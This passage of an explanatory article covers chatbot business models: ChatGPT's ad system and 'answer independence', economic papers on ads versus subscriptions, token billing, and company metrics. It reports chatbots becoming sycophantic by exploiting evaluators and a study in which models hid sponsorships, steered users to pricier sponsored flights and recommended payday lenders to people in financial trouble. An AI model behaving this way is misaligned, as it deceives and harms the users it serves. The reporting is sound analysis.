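Sycophancy can also arise without any revenue motive. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a result of models exploiting quirks in their human evaluators, who may simply like agreement. A researcher warned about it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, often without paying the developer. This suggests that a chatbot can become sycophantic even if its developer doesn't charge for it or count its daily users. Commercial influence is still possible, because the developers of these models are mostly companies and may have trained them on similar ratings.

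The commercial incentive matters more once the developer knows that its chatbot flatters users. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would probably get much the same flattery, but it would have less to lose if it corrected the flattery and some users left because they preferred the old version.

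## How advertising is added to chatbots

Until 2026, OpenAI earned little direct income from people who used ChatGPT without paying, however often they used it. Advertising changes that and gives OpenAI a new group of customers, advertisers, who care about what ChatGPT's users buy. OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers, a promise it calls "answer independence".

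### From a small test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in the US in February. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that the test covered logged-in adults using the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions stayed free of ads. Each ad appears below ChatGPT's answer and is labelled as sponsored. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, while Go users have to upgrade to avoid them.

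The first advertisers on ChatGPT had to commit at least $200,000 and paid about $60 for every thousand times an ad was shown. In May, OpenAI let businesses buy ads through a self-service site and pay per click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By 31 August, its recent ad revenue was equivalent to $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI had been selling ads for less than 200 days, so it hadn't yet earned that much.

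In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were in 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. The October figure includes every advertiser that has ever run a campaign and the August figure may not, so the number of advertisers may not have grown fivefold in two months.

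OpenAI has also introduced new kinds of ad. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking on an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The advertiser chooses what information its agent uses, such as a list of products, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. In October, OpenAI announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

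AdExchanger also reports that OpenAI's goal is $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. That would be about $83 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with less than $1 at the August rate. Meta earns about $71 a year from each daily user, if its third quarter of 2026 was typical. Even if ChatGPT doubled its audience, OpenAI would have to earn over 40 times as much from each person as it did in August. It could show more ads or charge more for them. An OpenAI executive declined to comment on the goal because the company has filed to go public.

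### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described the system in a post on 21 October. OpenAI built it around a separate language model called the orchestrator, which works out what a user wants over several messages, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Two other accounts, AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, describe the steps:

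1. The orchestrator reads the conversation and summarises it.
2. It writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy.
3. The ad system uses these queries to find candidate ads, filters out unsuitable ones and scores the rest.
4. The best candidates enter an auction, which selects a winner and sets the price.

In the post's example, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might write the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects. If the user allows personalised ads, the orchestrator can also draw on past conversations. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, said that someone who had wanted hiking shoes might see an ad for a discount on them days later, while asking for help with a work email.

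A search engine usually shows ads for things people have just typed in. The orchestrator can advertise things people haven't thought of buying. Gopalratnam gave the example of advertising a graphic design service to someone formatting a CV. This could be useful, but it also gives OpenAI many more chances to sell an ad.

According to OpenAI, the orchestrator first checks whether an ad has value for the user and considers the advertiser's interests only after that. How much protection this gives depends on how high OpenAI sets the bar. Here are three invented ads for the person going to Yosemite, who plans to drive there in their own car:

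| Ad | Value to the user (0 to 1) | Expected payment to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiking shoes | 0.7 | 3 cents |
| Camera | 0.4 | 5 cents |
| Rental car | 0.1 | 9 cents |

Suppose OpenAI shows the highest-paying ad that meets a minimum user value. The user sees the shoe ad if the minimum is 0.6, the camera ad if it is 0.3, and the useless rental car ad if it is 0.05, even though the orchestrator checks user value first. OpenAI's real rule is more complicated. Awan said the system would not show this person a rental car ad, and that a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid, as in Meta's and Google's auctions.

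OpenAI also has to measure user value. Awan said that users' preferences for brands show up in models that predict clicks and purchases. Clicks and purchases are proxies for user value, because an ad for a scam can get many clicks.

If no ad passes, ChatGPT shows none, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome". This makes sense even for a company that cares only about money, since Google found that people who see poor ads learn to ignore later ones. But OpenAI could gradually lower its standards to show ads in more conversations without breaking its promise of answer independence.

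### Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations

In February, OpenAI said it wouldn't show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics. In October, Datta told AdExchanger that OpenAI doesn't allow ads when people discuss their own mental health, but may allow them when people are learning about mental illness in general. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but someone who read the February statement probably wouldn't expect an ad while reading about depression.

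These conversations are also hard to tell apart, because people often ask about their own problems in general terms. ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", so OpenAI trains models to apply its written policies. If 1% of a million requests a minute concerned the user's own mental health, a model that recognised 99% of those would still miss 100 a minute, or 144,000 a day, though many of them would get no ad for other reasons.

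### What answer independence covers

OpenAI says the orchestrator works separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. If the answering model has no information about advertisers or their bids, it can't favour the highest bidder.

Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* provides some evidence that fits this description. An outside researcher recorded the data that ChatGPT sent to users' phones, with their consent. Ads arrived as separate objects alongside the text of the answer. One account received six different ads in six conversations, each related to the subject, though sometimes loosely. For example, someone planning a visit to the Great Wall saw an ad for Chinese food delivery.

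These recordings show what OpenAI's servers send out, but not what information the answering model receives. OpenAI is piloting independent checks with two verification companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes these as a way to keep ads away from unsuitable conversations. The checks address advertisers' worries about ad placement and wouldn't detect a biased answer.

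Free users can turn off ads in ChatGPT, so outside researchers could test whether its answers favour advertisers. They could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads, and count how often ChatGPT recommends each advertiser. If it recommended a brand in 20% of answers without ads and 22% with them, they would need about 6,600 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

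This test would miss any influence that affects both groups. Suppose OpenAI tries a version of ChatGPT that more often ends its answers with a question, such as "What is your budget?" People reveal something they might buy in 11% of conversations instead of 10%, so the orchestrator finds more opportunities and ad revenue rises. If OpenAI keeps the new version because of the extra revenue, advertising has changed how ChatGPT talks to everyone, including people who pay to avoid ads, even though no advertiser has influenced any particular answer.

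There is no public evidence that OpenAI chooses versions of ChatGPT this way. But Google's ads managers asked for product changes when revenue fell short, even though Google also kept its search and ads teams apart. OpenAI could address this worry by promising to ignore ad revenue when it decides how to train ChatGPT and which version to release, and by letting an outside auditor check that it keeps the promise.

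Awan also told AdExchanger that OpenAI isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT for longer. That is believable, because one question about hiking shoes may be worth more to an advertiser than an hour of conversation about philosophy. But OpenAI gains if people bring more of their shopping questions to ChatGPT, which Awan's statement about time spent doesn't address.

### What advertisers and OpenAI learn about users

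OpenAI has promised not to give advertisers access to users' conversations. It also doesn't show them the orchestrator's queries, and it gives them only totals, such as the number of clicks. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has no plans to change this. Advertisers can suggest where their ads might fit, but their suggestions don't guarantee placement. Limiting what advertisers see is good for privacy, but it also means they can't tell the public much about why ChatGPT shows their ads to particular people.

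In late summer, OpenAI introduced custom audiences, which let advertisers target people they already know about. An advertiser uploads a list of email addresses, phone numbers or advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches it to ChatGPT accounts. The news site 404 Media tested the ad system by buying two ads that told users OpenAI hires people to read their chats. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*, a Russian report on the test, says that an advertiser can target a list only if it has more than 25,000 matches. OpenAI said that it usually deletes the uploaded files within a day and doesn't tell advertisers which users matched.

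The minimum of 25,000 people stops an advertiser from singling out one person, but a group that size can still have something very specific in common. A lender with a list of 30,000 people who had missed a loan payment could advertise to them in ChatGPT if enough of them had accounts and OpenAI's other rules allowed it.

Users can turn off personalisation, but ChatGPT will still match ads to the current conversation. OpenAI isn't initially offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

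OpenAI learns more about users than its advertisers do. Buchodi found that links in ads open in a browser inside the ChatGPT app, so OpenAI can see which pages people visit after clicking. Shops can also install OpenAI's tracking code, which stores a marker in visitors' browsers for 30 days and reports which products they look at. Most campaigns are now priced by the click or optimised for results such as sales, and OpenAI needs this kind of data to predict who will buy.

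OpenAI executives have described the value of personal information differently. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Samantha Jacobson, who runs the company's advertising partnerships, said at an industry event that knowing who a person is "matters less" than knowing what they are trying to do. Her colleague Colleen Coulter had said that custom audiences added "an entirely new layer of relevance". Both can be true, but advertisers had complained that they couldn't target people precisely enough, and OpenAI gave them a way to do so within about seven months of the first ads.

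### What chatbots do when a company asks them to favour sponsors

OpenAI says it keeps ads away from the model that writes the answers. Another company could instead tell its chatbot which products to promote. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models from seven families behave in that situation. The study did not test ChatGPT's advertising system, and the models' only information about the sponsors came from the researchers' instructions.

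The researchers first listed seven ways a chatbot could put a sponsor ahead of the user. It could recommend a more expensive product, interrupt a purchase to suggest the sponsor's version, or use lies and flowery language to sell the sponsor's product. It could hide the sponsorship or a flaw in the product. It could also recommend a paid service for something it could do itself, or a service likely to harm the user.

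In the main experiment, the chatbot worked for a flight-booking company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. Its instructions suggested, but did not require, that it give those airlines priority. When a user asked for a recommendation, the chatbot had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's existing preference for an airline wouldn't distort the results.

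Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off, based on details such as their job, and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. A surgeon who follows the recommendation pays more for an equivalent flight, though one could defend the difference in treatment on the grounds that an extra $200 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner.

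To find out what influenced the models, the researchers varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%. They then fitted the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*w* + γ*rc*₂.

Here *c*₁ is the price of the cheap flight, *c*₂ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The number α measures the model's general tendency to recommend sponsored flights, β its response to the user's extra cost and γ its response to the company's commission. If the flights cost $300 and $550, the extra $250 is half the wealth of someone with $500 but about 0.1% of the wealth of someone with $200,000.

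Most models responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This suggests that the instruction to favour sponsors mattered more than how much the company stood to earn. However, some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

Some recommendations made little sense even for the company. When users could afford only the cheap flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of poorer users who couldn't afford either flight.

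The table shows results for four models from this experiment and the later ones. Ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of user.

| What the chatbot did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Suggested a sponsored flight to a user who had asked for another airline | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
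| Didn't disclose the sponsorship when making that suggestion | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Solved a maths problem, then promoted a paid study service | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
| Recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% | Over 60% | Over 60% | 0–1% |

None of the four did well on everything. Claude was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight or the payday lender, but it almost never disclosed that a flight it suggested was sponsored. Grok promoted sponsors the most and was the most open about it. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights themselves, although they relied on another language model to check the answers. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. For instance, the rate at which Claude suggested a sponsored flight is 28% to 50% in the text but higher in the results table.

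The payday loan result is the most worrying. The models had instructions to promote the lenders only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have followed them and recommended nothing. Claude's near-zero rate shows that a model can make that judgement.

A company can often change this behaviour with better instructions. Many chatbots recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to consider only the customer's interests. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, sometimes over 90% of the time. A company therefore needs to test whether its chatbot follows an instruction to put the customer first.

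A model that follows a booking company's suggestion is partly doing its job, since people expect a shop assistant to promote certain products. The results are therefore most relevant to shopping assistants and other chatbots that businesses run themselves. They also matter for ChatGPT, because most of these models followed a mild suggestion to favour sponsors. Users couldn't count on the model to refuse such a suggestion, so answer independence depends on OpenAI never making one.

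### Whether people notice ads in an answer

People often can't spot advertising in a chatbot's answers, which makes it more important to disclose sponsors. Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learnt about the ads, they considered them manipulative and intrusive.

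An A/B test based only on ratings would favour the unlabelled ads, just as it would favour a sycophantic chatbot. ChatGPT's ads are easier to recognise because they are labelled and appear below the answer.

### Critics and competitors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the best-known critics of advertising in chatbots. In 2024 he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". By November 2025 he was no longer completely opposed to ads, but said it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a higher place in ChatGPT's recommendations. OpenAI's current policy is consistent with this later position, because answer independence rules out paid rankings.

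OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. Only around 5% of users were paying in early 2025, according to estimates in The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Without ads, OpenAI might have to limit the free version more strictly. But OpenAI also needs the money for infrastructure. In late 2025 Altman said it was considering commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

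OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned as the ads test began in February. In an essay for the New York Times, she compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override them. OpenAI has since quickly expanded targeting and added new formats, which partly supports her concern, but there is no public evidence that it has let ads influence answers.

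Benji Shomair, who is in charge of making money from OpenAI's products, says the company puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last. He adds in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that OpenAI has refused some requests from advertising partners. This would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew what the partners wanted and how much revenue OpenAI gave up. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* that user trust and advertiser value are "often incompatible" goals.

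Anthropic has promoted its chatbot, Claude, as free of ads. Its Super Bowl commercials in February showed advice turning into sales pitches. In one, a therapist recommended a dating site to a man who had asked how to talk to his mother. Shomair called the commercials funny but said they misrepresented ChatGPT, where ads are separate from answers. He was right about the product OpenAI had launched.

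Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude is also a way to win customers. Daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and daily users rose by 11% after Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial attacking advertising. The figures show that Anthropic could do this without losing business, but not how many people chose Claude because it had no ads, since any Super Bowl commercial would probably have increased downloads. The promise will be harder to keep if subscriptions stop covering Anthropic's costs.

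### Rules on hidden advertising

US law already applies to some of what Wu and colleagues observed. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which can include advertising that looks like neutral advice. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which the FTC acted against a website that presented its rankings as objective, although companies could pay for a better position. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's flight without mentioning the sponsorship could be breaking the law in the same way. The FTC has also criticised companies that wear people down with repeated prompts, as a chatbot might if it kept suggesting another airline.

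Such rules will be harder to enforce against chatbots than against websites. Anyone could visit the ranking site and see the same list, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. A regulator would have to ask the same questions many times and compare the answers, as Wu and colleagues did, or require the company to hand over the chatbot's instructions.

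## Whether a different revenue model changes the objective

Companies that charge for subscriptions have a reason to want more use, as companies that sell ads do, because people tend to cancel subscriptions they rarely use. Critics of social media often blame advertising for the pursuit of engagement and recommend subscriptions instead. They argue that a company that sells ads wants people to keep scrolling, while one that charges a monthly fee only has to keep them satisfied.

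### What an extra hour is worth

The table shows what a company gains under each revenue model.

| Source of income | One more hour from an existing user | One more user | One more dollar spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More ads to sell | More people to show ads to | Pays off if it brings in over a dollar of advertising |
| Commission | Nothing, unless the person buys something | Another possible buyer | Pays off if it leads to enough extra sales |
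| Flat subscription | No extra fee, and higher running costs | Another monthly fee | Pays off if enough people join or stay |
| Fee per use | More use to bill | More use to bill | Pays off if customers pay over a dollar for the result |

A company has a reason to optimise for viewing time and ad clicks if it sells advertising, purchases if it runs a marketplace, renewals if it sells subscriptions, and billable use if it charges usage fees.

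Subscriptions and advertising can give companies similar incentives to increase viewing time. Suppose a video service charges $10 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months. If an extra hour of viewing every month cut cancellations to 4.9%, the average subscriber would stay for about 20.4 months and pay $4.08 more. That is 20 cents for each extra hour, the same as an advertising company would earn by showing 20 ads an hour at a cent each.

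The two companies still value different hours of viewing. The ad-funded company earns just as much from an hour that the viewer later regrets, while the subscription company gains only from hours that make people less likely to cancel. Regretted hours might also reduce cancellations, if people keep paying out of habit.

Cancellations are too rare for Netflix to judge most changes by them, so it relies on faster measures. A subscription company can therefore end up using much the same signals as an advertising company.

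An advertising company doesn't always want the most engagement, either. *Slide or Feed*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, models a video app that can either play recommended videos one after another or let people choose from several. Playing videos in sequence saves people effort, so they may watch more. But when the recommendations are only moderately good, letting people choose can earn the app more, because they pick videos they like better and put up with more ads. The paper doesn't test this prediction on a real app.

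### Why economic models disagree about advertising

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the main theoretical arguments against advertising. Its model assumes that everyone spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, so the harm comes from what people buy rather than from endless scrolling.

Ads in this model give people useful information about whether a product suits them, but sometimes make an unsuitable product look good. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users trust the ads too much. Suppose a gadget is worth $30 to half of all users and nothing to the rest. Its ad appeals to everyone who would like the gadget and to half of those who wouldn't, so two thirds of the people who like the ad would also like the gadget. A sophisticated user who likes the ad will pay up to $20, but a naive user who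 trusts it completely will pay $30.

If 80% of users are naive and the gadget costs almost nothing to make, the seller earns more by charging $30 than by charging $20. Naive buyers then lose $10 each on average. In the full model, people also choose how much to buy, and sophisticated users lose because they pay the higher price too. Competition between platforms helps only partly because naive users overvalue ads and are slow to leave a platform that shows them many.

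The result depends on how many users trust ads too much. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if no users do, a platform doesn't necessarily show too many ads.

Allain, Bourreau and Darlas (2025), in *Digital Business Models and Quality Investment*, are more favourable to advertising. They treat the annoyance of ads as a price that users pay, and define

return to ads = value of an ad to the advertiser / annoyance to the user.

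Suppose an ad is worth 3 cents to an advertiser and annoys the user as much as paying 2 cents. A platform that needs $3 per user can raise it with 100 ads, which together annoy the user as much as paying $2, so the ads are better for the user than a $3 fee. If each ad is as annoying as paying 4 cents, the same 100 ads are as bad for the user as paying $4, and the fee would be better.

When the return is below 1, both platforms in the model charge fees, which is also best for users. When it is slightly above 1, both still charge fees, although users would be better off if at least one relied on ads. This happens because users can't see how many ads a platform shows until they join. An ad-funded platform therefore has a reason to show too many, and because users expect this, advertising is less profitable than it could be.

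*Value Creation by Ad-Funded Platforms* (Langus and Lipatov, 2022) explains why advertising may particularly suit search engines and social networks. Most searches and posts are worth very little, so even the bother of entering card details could put people off. Anyone who leaves a social network also makes it less useful for others. Suppose a user has 50 contacts on a free network and values each at 10 cents a month, or $5 in total. If a $2 monthly fee drives away 20 of them, the user who stays gets $3 of value for $2, a net benefit of $1. However, the model leaves out privacy, and this omission favours advertising because targeted ads depend on personal data.

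The three papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how ads affect people. None of them models a platform that can choose between content people value and content that merely holds their attention, so they can't settle whether advertising makes feeds worse, as most critics complain.

### What happened when the ads changed

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people mind ads. In the study, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension cut the share of ads in the feed by 82%. That group spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks, and the effect on engagement was still small after nineteen weeks.

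Another group saw as many ads as before, but the extension replaced their targeted ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. This group clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. Neither change affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

The researchers then used these results to simulate a Facebook that charged a fee instead of showing ads. It made about as much profit as the ad-funded version, but users were worse off overall because people are much more sensitive to fees than to ads. In a simulation with both versions, about 17% of users paid to avoid ads.

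The experiment measured how users respond to ads, but the comparison with a fee is a prediction that assumes the quality of the content stays the same. The extension hid ads on the user's screen while Facebook still earned its money from advertising, so the experiment can't show how Facebook would rank posts if it depended on subscriptions. The users Facebook has kept ad-free since 2013 can't show this either, because the company still earns its money by showing ads to everyone else.

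Evidence from YouTube comes closer to showing how incentives change content, although it concerns video makers rather than YouTube's own ranking. YouTube used to allow mid-video ad breaks only in videos at least ten minutes long, and in November 2015 it launched a new tool for adding them. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) used the rule and the new tool to study more than a million videos by over 15,000 German YouTubers. Being able to show more ad breaks reduced their production of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points.

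The likely reason, according to ZEW, a German economic research institute that hosted a seminar on the study, is that many channels cover popular subjects, so viewers annoyed by extra ads can easily switch. Someone who makes the only good videos about repairing typewriters can add ad breaks with less risk.

This result seems to conflict with the model in *Content-hosting platforms* (Casner and Teh, 2022), in which competition for recommendations and ad revenue leads creators to make content with broad appeal, while selling memberships to fans favours niche content. Both papers could be right, because Casner and Teh compare ads with memberships, while Kerkhof compares fewer ad breaks with more. Extra ad breaks make watching less attractive, but a creator can show more of them when viewers have fewer alternatives.

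The ten-minute rule also gave someone with a nine-minute video a reason to add a minute. YouTube lowered the minimum to eight minutes in July 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Turns On Post-Roll Ads By Default On All 10-Minute, Monetizing Videos* (2021). That would help the maker of the nine-minute video but give someone with a seven-minute video the same reason to add a minute.

Kerkhof's study is good evidence that advertising rules affect what people make. It doesn't show what would happen if YouTube replaced ads with subscriptions, because YouTube relied on advertising throughout.

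### When a chatbot sells both ads and subscriptions

Companies often add advertising to a product that began without it. Platform Papers' *advertising is an emergent property* describes platforms that first avoided ads to protect their users' experience or their brand, then introduced ads after maturing. Many now sell plans with and without ads. Among streaming services that offered both in 2025, 46% of subscriptions included ads, according to industry figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

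*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company that makes this choice and has no competitors. The company sets each plan's price, amount of advertising and quality, which covers the AI model, how long it reasons and how many messages people can send. Higher quality costs more but makes ads more valuable, for example because the chatbot better understands what someone wants to buy. Ads reduce the benefit of that quality, because people may trust the answers less or hold back personal details.

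Without ads, the company has a reason to neglect people who wouldn't pay much. Any improvement to a cheap plan tempts premium customers to downgrade, so the company has to cut the premium price to keep them. In the model, half of all users get no useful service under pure subscription.

On the plans with the most ads, the company supplies

quality = (2*θ* − 1)(1 − δ) + λ,

or nothing if the result is negative. Here *θ* measures how much a user values quality, from 0 to 1, δ is the share of quality that the ads destroy, and λ is the extra ad revenue from each unit of quality. If λ is zero, the users who got nothing before still get nothing. Ads therefore pay for better service at the bottom only if better answers make the ads more valuable.

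The table applies the paper's formulas to three users. It uses values from one of Ji and colleagues' examples (δ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2) and multiplies the results by 100. The net benefit is what the service is worth to the user minus its price.

| | Low user (*θ* = 0.4) | Middle user (*θ* = 0.75) | High user (*θ* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, subscriptions only | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Quality after the effect of ads, both models | 5 | 24 | 90 |
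| Price, subscriptions only | 0 | 31 | 65 |
| Price, both models | 2 | 14 | 69 |
| Net benefit, subscriptions only | 0 | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| Net benefit, both models | 0.4 | 4.3 | 16.5 |

With ads, the low user gets a modest service instead of none. The middle user pays less but gets only half the quality, and is worse off overall. The high user sees no ads and gets the same service as before, but pays about 6% more. The company can raise the premium price without losing this customer because the middle plan is now a worse alternative.

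In this model, a limit on advertising can help users if ads reduce a plan's quality enough. In an example where the heaviest advertising destroys 90% of a plan's quality, capping advertising at 78% of the maximum gives users 18% more total benefit than a ban and 55% more than no limit. With the values in the table, however, even a slight limit reduces users' total benefit because some people at the bottom lose useful service.

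ChatGPT's plans look similar, with ads on the cheaper ones and none on the more expensive ones. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that ads have changed quality as they predict. The company they model also has no competitors, while a ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a price rise can switch to Claude.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot company that has competitors and decides whether to show an ad with each answer. The best policy is to show an ad only if it earns more now than an ad-free answer would earn later by keeping the user or winning a subscription. Suppose an ad earns 3 cents and a new subscriber is worth $200. An ad-free answer that raises the chance of a subscription by 0.05 percentage points is worth 10 cents, so the company should leave out the ad. If the increase is only 0.01 points, the ad-free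 answer is worth 2 cents and the company should show the ad.

In a simulation with 500 users, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. Stronger competitors made ad-free answers more attractive. However, the researchers assumed that seeing ads makes people more likely to leave, so the simulation can't confirm that it does. On Facebook, removing most ads had only a small effect on use. Chatbot users may be more sensitive to ads, but someone would have to measure that.

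### Fees for tokens and flat fees

Businesses that use AI models through the cloud usually pay for each token the model writes, so a longer answer brings the provider more money. When a subscriber has already paid a flat fee, a longer answer only adds to the provider's costs.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on the computing power to produce them. The table shows what the provider gains or loses from a million answers, excluding the flat fee.

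| Length of each answer | Fee per token | Flat fee already paid |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | $1,800 | −$1,200 |
| 600 tokens | $3,600 | −$2,400 |
| 300 tokens, reported as 360 | $2,400 | −$1,200 |

The last row is possible because customers can read the answer but can't see how the model divided it into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens. A dishonest provider could report four and charge twice as much for the same word.

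If providers had to reveal how likely the model was to choose each token, customers could challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. But the researchers wrote a program that finds divisions with more tokens that still look plausible. In tests with several open models, the extra revenue often exceeded the cost of running the program.

The paper proves that a provider must charge in proportion to the number of characters to remove the incentive to misreport tokens. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider divides it into tokens. Charging by the character would still reward long-winded answers, although customers can see the padding and complain. They can't see the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering, which providers may also bill by the token. The paper shows that providers have an incentive and a method to overcharge, but doesn't accuse any of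 them of doing so.

A flat fee gives the provider a reason to use less computing power. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 questions in that time. A large model costs 1.2 cents per answer and a small one costs 0.2 cents. If the large model answers every question, the provider spends $12 and keeps $8. If the provider sends 700 of them to the small model, it spends $5 and keeps $15.

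Some subscribers may notice worse answers and leave. If 4% cancelled each month before the change, the provider still gains unless cancellations rise above 7.5%, because $8 a month at 4% and $15 a month at 7.5% both give $200 over an average subscription. The subscriber loses nothing when the small model answers just as well, as it might for a simple translation. On harder questions, people may not realise they could have had a better answer. This prediction is based on costs, and testing it would require knowing which model answered each question and how well the large one would have done.

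A flat fee gives a chatbot company less reason to prolong conversations than advertising does. But it offers little protection against sycophancy, because a flattering answer costs no more to produce than a candid one of the same length.

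## How firms present what their data show

Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that run them. A company can mislead people without inventing numbers, because it decides what to measure, what to compare its product with, which results to publish and who may check them. Honest researchers have to make the same decisions, so there is usually a possible explanation other than an intent to mislead. Many of the companies' accusers are suing them or competing with them, and they also choose which evidence to present.

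### More searches as proof of happier users

In August 2025 Google defended AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it puts above many search results. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Liz Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that people were "happier with the experience" and searching more than ever.

Google may have good survey evidence that people are happier, but Reid's post contains none, and the number of searches is a poor substitute. As Ben Gomes noted in 2019, Google could also raise that number by making search worse. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

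### Views shorter than three seconds

Companies also choose what to measure for their advertisers. For two years, the average viewing time Facebook gave advertisers left out every video view shorter than three seconds, as Benton Institute's *Facebook Reaches Proposed Settlement in Video Measurement Lawsuit* explains. If 40 out of 100 people scroll past a video almost at once and the other 60 watch for 10 seconds, the true average is about 6 seconds, but Facebook's method gives 10, which is 67% too high.

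Facebook disclosed the problem in 2016. It told the advertising agency Publicis Media that the average viewing time was probably 60% to 80% too high (Fortune, 2016). Advertisers sued and later claimed it was 150% to 900% too high. If the uncounted views lasted almost no time, Facebook's range implies that about four in ten views ended within three seconds, and the advertisers' range implies six to nine in ten.

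Facebook called the problem an error and said it had not affected billing. The advertisers replied that the inflated average made video ads look more valuable and so pushed up prices, according to MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics*. Both statements could be true, because advertisers who expect more from an ad will bid more for it, even if Facebook bills them correctly.

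In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million to settle the case but maintained that it was "without merit" (Fortune, 2019). The advertisers' lawyers had said internal records showed the inflation was "far from an honest mistake", according to Gibbs Law Group's *Facebook Video Metrics Lawsuit Settlement*. The settlement left that claim untested, and the lawyers, who stood to receive up to $12 million, had a financial incentive to state it strongly.

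Someone at Facebook may have had an innocent reason for leaving out short views, because people often scroll past a video without meaning to play it. That would be a sensible way to measure how long interested people watch, but Facebook called the result the "average duration of video viewed".

### Accounts counted as people

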